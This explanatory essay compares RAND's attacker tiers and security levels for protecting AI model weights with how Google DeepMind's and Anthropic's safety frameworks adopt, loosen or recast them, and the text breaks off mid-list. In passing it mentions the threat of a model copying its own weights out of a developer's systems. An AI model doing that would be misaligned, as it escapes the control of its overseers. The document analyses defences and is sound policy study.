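# How AI developers use RAND's attacker tiers without its security measures

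## RAND's attacker tiers, security levels and lists of measures

Companies that build advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities in a model to the safeguards the company will apply. These policies usually cover theft of the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the company's permission or supervision. A promise to prevent this is hard to word because a system that keeps out an amateur may hardly slow an intelligence service.

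In May 2024, the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. The report sorts attackers into five tiers, defines five security levels by the tier of attacker that a system can likely stop, and lists the measures a system would probably need to reach each level. Some developers have since adopted the tiers or the levels but choose their own measures. How much this weakens a developer's security promise depends partly on how RAND linked the levels to the measures.

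### Why the weights matter

A developer sets a model's weights by training it on huge quantities of data, so the weights contain the results of that training. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) by RAND's 2024 estimate. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

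For public safety, the loss of control matters more than the money. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo explained that a developer can't monitor how a thief uses a private copy of its model, and that further training can remove the refusals the developer trained in. Misuse worried him most, and he pointed out that a stolen model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after a competitor releases a better one.

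RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. One of them, Meta's Llama in 2023, is poor evidence of how likely a guarded model is to leak. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Meta was giving the weights to nearly anyone who asked and meant to release them anyway.

RAND analyzed only theft of the weights, not theft of training data or source code, sabotage of a model, or misuse through the ordinary customer interface. Weights are easier to guard than some other secrets. The file for a leading model runs to terabytes, so copying it tends to attract notice, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture. Most people who work with a model also never need to read the weights directly.

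### Five attackers and five levels

RAND calls its attacker tiers operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and grades an operation by its people, time, money, infrastructure and prior access. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, each correspond to one tier.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical cases | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
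| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, capable groups on low-priority attacks | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with few resources but significant access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
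| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, over several years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 |

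The same organisation can fall into several tiers. RAND says the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but mount OC5 operations only rarely. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks at random. "Secure against states" is therefore an incomplete claim unless it includes how much effort the state makes. RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and they are unevenly spaced. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3.

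OC3 is unusual because it includes both outside criminal groups and insiders. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly. The SL3 list therefore includes the measures for both.

RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system can stop, whatever security measures it uses. An SL3 system, for instance, is one that "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. RAND doesn't quantify "likely", and it uses weaker wording for the highest level, SL5, which describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations of the highest priority. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

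RAND lists the measures separately from the levels' goals, in what it calls a benchmark. For each level, the benchmark describes an example system with the concrete controls and policies that RAND estimates are the minimum for meeting the goal. A developer could in principle meet the goal by other means. It could also implement every measure on the list and still lose its weights to the attacker in question, if it implemented them badly or in the wrong circumstances. The link between the measures and the level is an expert estimate, so the method behind that estimate matters a good deal.

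### How RAND built the lists

Nevo's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, the kind of company that would have to carry out the measures, and eight of those fourteen worked in security. The others were twelve information security specialists, six from government and six from the security industry, along with four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The team also drew on academic papers, government guidance, commercial security reports and press accounts of past breaches.

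From these sources it compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct ways of reaching the weights or of getting a step closer to them. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
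- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

The team listed an attack vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them reported real uses that remain secret.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each tier, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent, with even steps between. Each score applies to a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. An attack counts as successful if it helps the attacker get the weights, even if further steps are needed. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a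 conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average.

A rule ties the scores to the lists. A measure against a particular vector enters at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Five of RAND's rows show it at work:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences enter at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
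| Finding and using a single zero-day (a flaw unknown to the vendor) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks (reading secrets from, say, power use or radio emissions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Of the 38 vectors, ten score above 1 even for amateurs (OC1). Another five first score above 1 at OC2, fourteen at OC3, eight at OC4, and one, military takeover, at OC5. OC3 adds the most vectors, which partly explains why the SL3 list is so much more demanding than the SL2 list.

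A score of 1 still allows up to a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. At 20 per cent, five independent attempts would produce at least one success about two times in three. Applied alone, the rule could therefore leave open a route that sometimes works for the attacker the level is meant to stop. But RAND scored the vectors against a weakly defended company, and a system with all the measures on the SL3 list should be harder to attack. A successful vector is also often only one step in a longer attack.

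Besides applying the rule, RAND weighed matters that don't belong to any single attack vector, such as how measures interact and how much redundancy a system needs in case some defences fail. It also circulated drafts, took in comments and looked for compromises where experts disagreed, and it says that it did not follow a strict formula. For example, RAND lists two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and feasibility scores cannot produce those numbers. RAND justifies the layers as protection against attackers who hold an occasional zero-day. By the table above, a defence against single zero-days belongs in SL2, but the layers first appear at SL3. The lists are best read as structured professional judgement, with the scores as one input.

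### From SL2 to SL3

Each level's list includes every measure from the levels below it. SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice applied without gaps, such as encrypted storage, an uneditable log of every sensitive action, phishing drills, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. SL3 tightens many of these measures.

| Measure | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Security updates (RAND's example deadlines) | 7 days for personal devices, 21 for production systems | 2 days and 7 days for critical updates |
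| Where the weights sit | On servers only, never on laptops; the developer blocks or hunts for copies that break the rules | In a few centrally managed locations; researchers cannot simply make another copy |
| Who can reach them | Relevant employees, including the full development team | At most 100 people through an interface that limits output, 50 on an isolated network, 20 with power to copy |
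| Security staff | Qualified responders on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger |

More fundamentally, the levels differ in which attackers they are meant to stop. OC2 attackers start with no access to the organisation, and RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could therefore implement every SL2 measure and still lack adequate protection against a bribed engineer.

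In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described a hypothetical chief executive who gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98 per cent confident in each of them. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation assumes that the employees act independently, and the 98 per cent is only an illustration, though Nevo doubted that any chief executive knows 50 people that well. This risk is why SL3 aims both to cut the number of people with access and to reduce what each of them can do with it.

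The second aim leads to restricted interfaces. At SL3 even authorised staff lose the ability to read the weights directly, with one closely guarded exception. RAND offers three arrangements:

- The security team certifies a small set of functions that are hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server, but the server limits how much data can leave.
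- Researchers work freely with the weights in a sealed room, on machines with no outside connection, and carry no electronic storage in or out.

RAND gives an example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour for the server. At that rate, copying a full one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND still advises a large safety margin, because a compressed copy works nearly as well as the original and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. It suggests assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, which reduces the time to at most about 28 years. RAND also warns that the approach may fail if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

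SL3 also requires multiparty authorisation. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and the system must not let anyone bypass them, for example with a command that forces a change through. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy of the full weights. These rules prevent a rogue employee, or an outsider with one stolen password, from changing the code or copying the weights alone.

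As part of an insider threat programme, the developer runs background checks on all employees, screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious conduct. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken information out, which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

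RAND's SL3 list includes honeypots, which are decoys. For example, a developer might leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use, so that any access sets off an alarm. RAND adds that many experts think honeypots are ineffective. A competent security team might therefore have a good reason to leave them out, even though they are on a list of estimated minimum measures.

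For SL2, an accredited outside firm reviews the system and tries to break in. For SL3, the developer hires an elite external red team, a group that plays the attacker, and funds it well enough to attempt complicated attacks. The developer also gives the team the system's design, its code and working employee credentials so that it can test what an insider could do.

Each of the two independent security layers must hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. Testers examine the layers separately, and RAND counts the system's security as having failed if either one fails. This strict measure specifies a property the layers must have, but RAND does not say which two layers to build.

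Above SL3, the measures start to change how the company operates. At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave, and a security team of about 100 can overrule product managers. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network or inside sealed devices that, as far as RAND knew, no one had built.

### What RAND says the lists are for

RAND's text supports two different readings here, and the later dispute over developers' commitments depends partly on which part of the text a reader emphasizes. RAND writes that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them, and recommendations must fit the circumstances of the particular system. Even where the SL3 list names an existing US government standard, RAND repeats that the benchmark itself is not a standard. Google has since relied on this caveat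 in adopting the levels without the measures.

The same chapter presents the measures as the estimated "minimum requirements" of a system that meets the level's goal. RAND observes that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, which makes them easy to tailor. But without a shared way to relate threats, measures and results, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what stops a given attacker. RAND finds this tolerable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when the company's security affects society at large. Its own benchmarks are therefore more prescriptive, though it grants that an overly prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs.

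By early 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first safety frameworks. RAND remarked that such policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but that none had yet set out concrete plans for security measures. It offered its own levels as a rough blueprint for developers to consider. Its larger aim, according to its summary, was a "shared language" between developers and policymakers about threats, defences and results. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, has the same aim for research know-how and uses a separate set of levels, which it calls "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

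RAND intends its benchmarks for calibration, to help a reader judge what result a set of measures is likely to produce. It distinguishes an organisation that achieves similar goals in a slightly different way from one whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect at that level. On this reading, a developer can substitute one measure for another, such as a better alarm for honeypots, but needs to explain any measure it omits. Extra effort elsewhere does not justify an omission, since RAND insists that strong defences against malicious code do not make up for weak ones against bribery or break-ins. If a developer cites SL3 without naming any measures, outsiders cannot compare its security with the benchmark.

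RAND also does not specify which level a given model needs, and its benchmarks apply only once someone has chosen a level. The right level depends on the model's capabilities, whether they threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts agreed more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. They converged on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they differed over details, with some wanting the whole level slightly higher or lower and others wanting to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 list would suffice against every attacker, including states, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The feasibility scores were also closer together for OC1 to OC3 than for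 the two state tiers. A developer that departs from the SL2 list is therefore departing from something near a professional consensus, whereas departing from the SL4 list may only mean agreeing with some of RAND's own interviewees.

The experts also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Some considered limits on output rate an extremely useful defence that would do little to hinder legitimate work, but critics called them ineffective and harmful. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that sound basic infrastructure is valuable and that confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights in a protected area even while the model runs, is promising. In 2024, RAND considered that technique not yet ready for production.

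RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which ones provide the most protection. Their views on how much protection each measure provides varied significantly, and varied more at the higher levels. This matters for any developer that wants to choose its own controls, because replacing one measure with another requires judging how much protection the original provided.

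## Google's framework: RAND's levels without RAND's measures

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published four versions of its safety framework. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capabilities at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. One CCL covers models that would help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google now recommends a security level for the model weights at each CCL. Since February 2025, it has taken the level numbers from RAND, while stating in each version that they do not refer to RAND's lists of measures.

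### Version 1.0: Google's own levels

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. RAND had not yet published its final report, so Google linked to the 2023 interim report. The framework defined five security levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4, each with a short list of measures. The top four each had a rough RAND equivalent.

| Google's level in 2024 | Example measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
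|---|---|---|
| 0, status quo | Multi-factor authentication, basic access control, red-team tests | None given |
| 1, controlled access | Locked-down storage for models, separation of development models from production models | 3 |
| 2, lockdown of unilateral access | Software that stops people outside the core research team from reaching the raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | 3 to 4 |
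| 3, high-trust developer environments | Access only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
| 4, advanced protection | AI chips that shield the weights while the model runs, dedicated hardware for valuable models | 5 |

These lists were far shorter than RAND's, but they were specific enough for an outsider to ask whether Google had, say, moved its developers onto hardened workstations. They were also specific enough to criticise. A 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, objected that some staff would keep the ability to reach the weights alone at every level but the top one. The critic was also surprised to find the status quo at level 0, having assumed that Google was already near its own level 2 or 3. (Google described level 0 as "industry standard" controls, so it may not have been describing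 its own defences.)

In Version 1.0, Google left matching security levels to CCLs for later. It stated more firmly that if security lagged behind a model's abilities, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take extra steps to make sure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security.

### Version 2.0: "rather than the benchmarks"

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February, dropped Google's own levels and their measures. Instead, it recommended a level of "security controls and detections" for each misuse CCL, "generally aligned with" a numbered RAND level. In the accompanying post, Google DeepMind (2025) described this as a way to see where the strongest protection is needed, while balancing risk reduction with "fostering access and innovation".

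Readers could now see how much security Google thought each dangerous capability needed, but no longer which controls it had in mind. Google wrote that when it cited RAND's levels, it meant "the security principles in their framework, rather than the benchmarks". It quoted RAND's caveat that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime to support this.

Google recommended SL2 for its CBRN capability and both of its cyber capabilities. On its 2024 scale, the first step above the status quo had roughly corresponded to RAND's level 3. For most of the capabilities in the new table, Google was recommending less security than the first upgrade on its old scale. This did not break a commitment, because Google had not assigned levels to capabilities in 2024.

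Google softened two other phrases. A response plan for a model without sufficient safeguards now "may involve" a hold on deployment or development. Google also wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that condition in the next version, though it still maintains that its precautions protect society only if the rest of the industry takes them too.

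### Version 3.0: what a level "may include"

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) followed on 22 September. Google now wrote of RAND's "goals and principles" where it had written only "principles", and moved the sentence that sets aside the benchmarks into a footnote. It also added three footnotes about measures:

- Level 2 "may include" access management, physical security, authentication, security for staff devices, secure storage of models, and work to find weaknesses and respond to suspicious activity.
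- Level 3 may add measures "designed to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure, and prevent data exfiltration" (unauthorised copying out).
- Level 4 may add isolation of the weights, better data centre security, further hardening and a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer points at which an attacker can get in.

Google's footnotes mostly list categories of control, such as "authentication measures". RAND's SL1 lets staff confirm a login with a text message or an app, while SL2 calls for a physical security key. Both are authentication measures, so a company that had only reached RAND's SL1 on this point would still fit Google's footnote on level 2. The footnotes also use the word "may", so a developer could leave out any item and still be consistent with them.

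### What "goals and principles" can refer to

Google refers readers to pages 21 and 22 of the RAND report, which briefly define each of the five levels by the attackers that a system at that level can stop. RAND says there that it designates "security goals" for each level and then associates them with suggested measures. A level's goal, then, is to stop the attackers named in its definition.

It is harder to tell what "principles" refers to, because RAND doesn't use the word on either page that Google cites. The closest match is a few pages later, in the "bottom lines" that follow each list of measures. For SL3, these include cutting the attack surface aggressively and assuming that the attacker already has some unexpected access. A developer that adopted these ideas would be making a promise about how it designs its systems, but Google never mentions them.

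Google's framework uses RAND's levels without RAND's measures or any identifiable principles, so only the attackers are left to define each level. "Security level 3" in the framework is therefore most naturally read as a promise to stop a named kind of attacker with controls the developer chooses. Even that promise is qualified, because Google commits to controls "at a level generally aligned with" RAND's and does not say how far they could differ.

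Google quotes RAND's caveat accurately, but on the same two pages RAND also warns that an organisation can follow an overly flexible framework and still end up insecure.

Google also applies the levels to the threat of a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. It acknowledges in a footnote that RAND's framework is "not specifically designed" for this case but calls it the most useful reference available.

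### The levels in version 3.1

Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and it appears to be the current version. It was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list of versions in late July. The contents page of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, includes assessments against Tracked Capability Levels, a category that Google introduced in version 3.1 for harm that is significant but less than severe.

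Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the footnote about RAND's goals, principles and benchmarks unchanged but revises some of the recommended security levels. It moves the three CCLs for misuse from level 2 to a new Security Level 2+ and keeps the two for machine learning research and development (ML R&D) at levels 3 and 4.

| Capability | Level | Google's reasons for security | Google's reasons against more |
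|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift: helps actors with low to medium resources to cause severe harm | 2+ | Some CBRN threats are hard to defend against, so a leak could be highly damaging | The actors who would gain most are unlikely to threaten the weights as an OC3 group could |
| Cyber uplift: gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defence and social adaptation would limit the harm, so the cost to innovation is probably not justified |
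| Harmful manipulation (exploratory): can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | None given separately | The harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself, which counts against measures that are costly to innovation |
| ML R&D acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress | 3 | A thief could move faster towards more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI | The speed-up will come from systems of models built into workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
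| ML R&D automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities, perhaps with catastrophic results | None; Google accepts substantial costs to innovation but wants the whole field to bear them |

Google mentions drawbacks for innovation in four of the five rows, and in three of them the drawbacks count against a higher level, but it does not estimate how large they are. RAND gives some idea of what they might be. It notes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, give full access to the weights and so would not satisfy any of its suggested interfaces for SL3. Researchers would have to rebuild those tools or work in a sealed room. That is a real drawback, but Google's framework gives readers no way to judge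 whether it outweighs the risk of theft.

The reasoning about CBRN weapons is weaker. Google argues that the people whom such a model would help most could not mount a serious theft. But a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, after which anyone could run the model. RAND's OC3 also includes insiders with few resources of their own, so a poorly resourced person can still belong to the tier that Google considers unlikely.

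This sentence about OC3 dates from version 3.0, where Google used it to explain why SL2 was enough. Version 3.1 repeats it almost word for word next to a level that Google designed to address insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Presumably Google now uses it to explain why it stopped short of level 3.

### Security Level 2+

Google defines the new level as RAND's SL2 plus further measures "designed to address risks from" insiders and from well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. These additional attackers roughly match RAND's OC3, which includes insiders and organised criminals. RAND defines an SL3 system as one that can likely stop OC3 attackers.

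Google gives six examples of what the additional measures "may include". Some have close counterparts among RAND's measures for SL3.

| Google's example for 2+ | Nearest measure in RAND's lists |
|---|---|
| Dedicated insider risk teams | SL3: an insider threat programme |
| Background checks and ID verification for staff with sensitive access | SL3: background checks on all employees, repeated screening of those with access to weights |
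| Red-teaming that simulates well-resourced adversaries, including advanced persistent threat groups (skilled attackers who stay hidden for long periods) | SL3: a well-funded elite external red team |
| Active hunting for intruders, with incident response at all hours | SL2 for the round-the-clock response; SL3 for frequent checks for a compromise |
| Review of training data for tampering | None; RAND left the poisoning of training data out of its analysis |
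| Processing of untrusted inputs only in sandboxes (sealed-off environments) | None by name at SL3; RAND mentions sandboxes at SL4 |

Half of the examples resemble items on RAND's SL3 list, though Google's versions are looser. Google does not specify that the red team comes from outside the company, or how often it repeats the checks on staff. Round-the-clock response is already part of RAND's SL2, so it would add nothing at a company that had implemented all of SL2. Version 3.1 also lists background checks among Google's existing "baseline controls" against misuse of models by employees, so some of Security Level 2+ may describe what Google was doing before it created the level.

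RAND's SL3 relies heavily on technical limits: caps on how many people can reach the weights, interfaces that prevent even authorised staff from copying them, two-person approval for changes to sensitive code, and two independent layers of defence. None of these appears among Google's examples for Security Level 2+. Google mentions measures to prevent unilateral access and exfiltration only in its footnote on level 3. Judging by the examples, level 2+ deals with insiders mainly by vetting staff, watching for insider threats and testing the defences. Vetting makes it less likely that an employee is disloyal, but it doesn't limit what a disloyal employee can take.

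This may be why the label stays at 2. Google could have concluded that vetting and monitoring would make an OC3 attack harder without making it likely to fail. In that case, a claim to SL3 would be false and "2+" would be accurate. RAND calls its tiers thresholds along a continuum, so a system can fall between two of them. But Google has not said that this was its reasoning, and the new level fits awkwardly with Google's own footnote. If Google's levels stand for RAND's goals and not its measures, each level should correspond to a set of attackers that it can stop. RAND has no tier between OC2 and OC3, and Google fills the gap by describing measures, the part of RAND's report that it says it is not using.

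It is fairly safe to infer from the 2+ label that Google now thinks the weights of a model with dangerous CBRN, cyber or manipulation abilities need more protection from insiders and organised criminals than RAND's SL2 provides, and that it is not recommending SL3 for those models. The label does not imply that a system at 2+ would probably stop a determined insider, because "designed to address risks from" an attacker is a weaker phrase than RAND's "can likely thwart". It also doesn't show which of the six examples Google has put in place. Google adds that its overall defences "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends, so the label doesn't set an upper limit on its security either.

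GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, hosts a review of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which one of its staff wrote in a personal capacity. The review considers the update an improvement and singles out the stronger security standard as "especially valuable" at a time when more people see insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. This seems right as a judgement about Google's aims. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, Google could have met its recommendation for a model with dangerous CBRN abilities without any defence aimed at insiders. The review also credits Google with a commitment to the higher standard, but Google uses the word "recommend".

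### When a model may proceed without the recommended level

Google's recommendations describe the minimum security it thinks all frontier developers should apply to models with a given capability. The binding rules for Google's own models are in a separate passage on when the company will accept a risk.

For a model that has reached a CCL, Google DeepMind will consider the security acceptable for further development or deployment if any one of these holds:

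- The protection of the weights has reached the recommended level.
- Google "otherwise" assesses its security as adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles.
- Google assesses that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Suppose a future Google model substantially accelerates AI research, so the recommended level is 3. Google finds that its defences fall short of RAND's goal for SL3, but that another company protects a similar model no better. Under the second condition, Google can judge its security adequate and proceed. It would have complied with its framework, even though the recommendation of level 3 had no effect on what it did. The comparison with other models is only an example of grounds for adequacy, so Google could also rely on grounds that it hasn't published.

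A reasonable argument supports the condition. If a thief can get an equally dangerous model from a poorly guarded company, stronger security at Google does little for public safety and slows Google down. Google makes a version of this argument when it says its recommendations would be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applied them. The argument is strongest when the other model is already freely available, and much weaker when that model is merely guarded to the same standard, because each additional weakly protected model gives thieves another chance. The argument also assumes that Google can tell how well its competitors protect their weights.

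Google has made this kind of exception easier to use over time. In version 2.0, it reserved the right to adjust a recommended level if a model's abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, the corresponding example has been a publicly available model with similar abilities and weaker security, whether or not that model has caused harm.

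The list of acceptance conditions also dates from version 3.0. Google introduced it there with "if, for example", so the list was only illustrative. In version 3.1 Google deleted "for example", which makes the rule firmer, but the rule still includes an open-ended judgement of adequacy. Neither version repeats the earlier language about putting a model on hold. Google recommends no security level for the new Tracked Capability Levels, which leaves its own judgement as the main test.

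Google applies a more formal procedure to the safeguards on how people use a model than to the security of its weights. Before it releases a model that has reached a CCL, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must approve it. For security, Google says that its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments and that it makes improvements based on the results, but it does not promise a written argument that the weights are safe from the attackers in question. The GovAI reviewer found the governance section thin in general because it does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when Google's internal teams disagree.

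## Anthropic's framework: from a list of measures to a list of attackers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started out closer to RAND than Google did. Anthropic (2023) released version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September, eight months before RAND's final report, and developed the policy's security measures in consultation with the report's authors. In it, Anthropic committed both to stopping certain attackers and to putting those measures in place. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy twice. The first rewrite retained the commitment to stop those attackers but loosened the measures, and the second made protection against the strongest attackers a recommendation to the industry.

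### Version 1.0: a goal and a list

Anthropic organised the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic had at the time. ASL-3 would cover a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to need stronger security than the company had in place.

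As in RAND's report, each level had a security goal and a list of measures. The goal for ASL-3 was that non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights and that states should be unable to do so "without significant expense". An appendix listed the measures as "security themes" that Anthropic committed to, six for ASL-2 and eight more for ASL-3. Some were vague, such as "diverse security experience". Others were specific, requiring that staff reach the weights only through managed interfaces, that sensitive steps need more than one person, and that honeypots be in place. None of the themes included numbers like RAND's caps on how many people have access.

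Anthropic described the appendix as a preview. It said that once RAND's report was out, it would publish a "more comprehensive list" of the measures it had implemented at each level.

### Version 2.0: attackers in and out of scope

In October 2024, after RAND's report had come out, Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its policy, which made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also said it had learned from the policy's first year that its policies needed more flexibility. But the four lapses it reported all concerned tests of what its models could do, such as an evaluation that finished three days late, so they are weak evidence that the security themes were unworkable.

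Judging by Anthropic's change log, the security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stayed the same until version 2.2 (2025), which amended one footnote. Version 2.2 requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. It covers hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack indiscriminately. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Version 1.0 also excluded those ten groups, but it promised "some defense" against states. Anthropic says it excludes the strongest attackers because further testing should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not make them much more dangerous.

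To meet the standard, Anthropic has to model the threats, follow established security frameworks, plan audits, and document how models on other companies' systems meet the same criteria. The standard lists controls in broad families, mostly introduced with "We expect this will include". RAND's report is one of eight sources of guidance that Anthropic will follow "where appropriate". The table compares four controls in the two versions and in a non-binding plan that Anthropic published alongside version 2.0.

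| Control | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Non-binding plan (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Indirect, through managed interfaces, with no direct downloads | Strong access controls, expected to include minimising and monitoring access | Research tools without direct access to weights; temporary access that needs approval |
| Insiders | A programme that requires multi-party controls and rewards reporting | Employees in scope; "robust controls" against some of them, none named | Clearance levels, a structured insider threat programme, staff education |
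| Decoys | Effective honeypots | Expected to include "intruder deception techniques" | Honeypots, including fake model weights |
| Red team | A dedicated team with ongoing access to design and code, which tests for insider threats | Plans for regular independent testing by renowned experts | Outside experts who simulate insider and supply chain attacks, plus an in-house team |

Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have broken a stated commitment if it let researchers download the weights of an ASL-3 model to their own machines. Version 2.0 no longer ruled this out, and Anthropic could argue that it had minimised and monitored such downloads, though the argument might be a poor one.

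Although weaker in some respects, Version 2.0 asked for independent checks of the threat model, audits of whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and a written report arguing that the company met the standard. Google doesn't promise a report of this kind. Anthropic also set a staffing figure of roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees working on security or closely related tasks. The lower figure matches the one in RAND's SL3 list. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has met the standard.

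### The measures Anthropic disclosed

The October 2024 plan describes 17 security safeguards and is often more specific than the 2023 themes in version 1.0. For instance, an employee who wants access to the weights must use a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. The plan also includes regular sweeps for listening devices and a ban on unapproved software on staff machines. Several of the safeguards resemble measures on RAND's SL3 list, but the plan did not bind Anthropic to them.

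Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what was in place by May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could not rule this out. The report explains four of the security measures in some detail:

- **Limits on outgoing data.** Anthropic restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, the same idea as RAND's limits on output. It called its version preliminary and gave no rate. Over time it expected the limits to become low enough that a thief would struggle to copy the weights before anyone noticed.
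- **Two-party control.** Anthropic had put the planned rules for access to the weights into force, and each permission now expires automatically.
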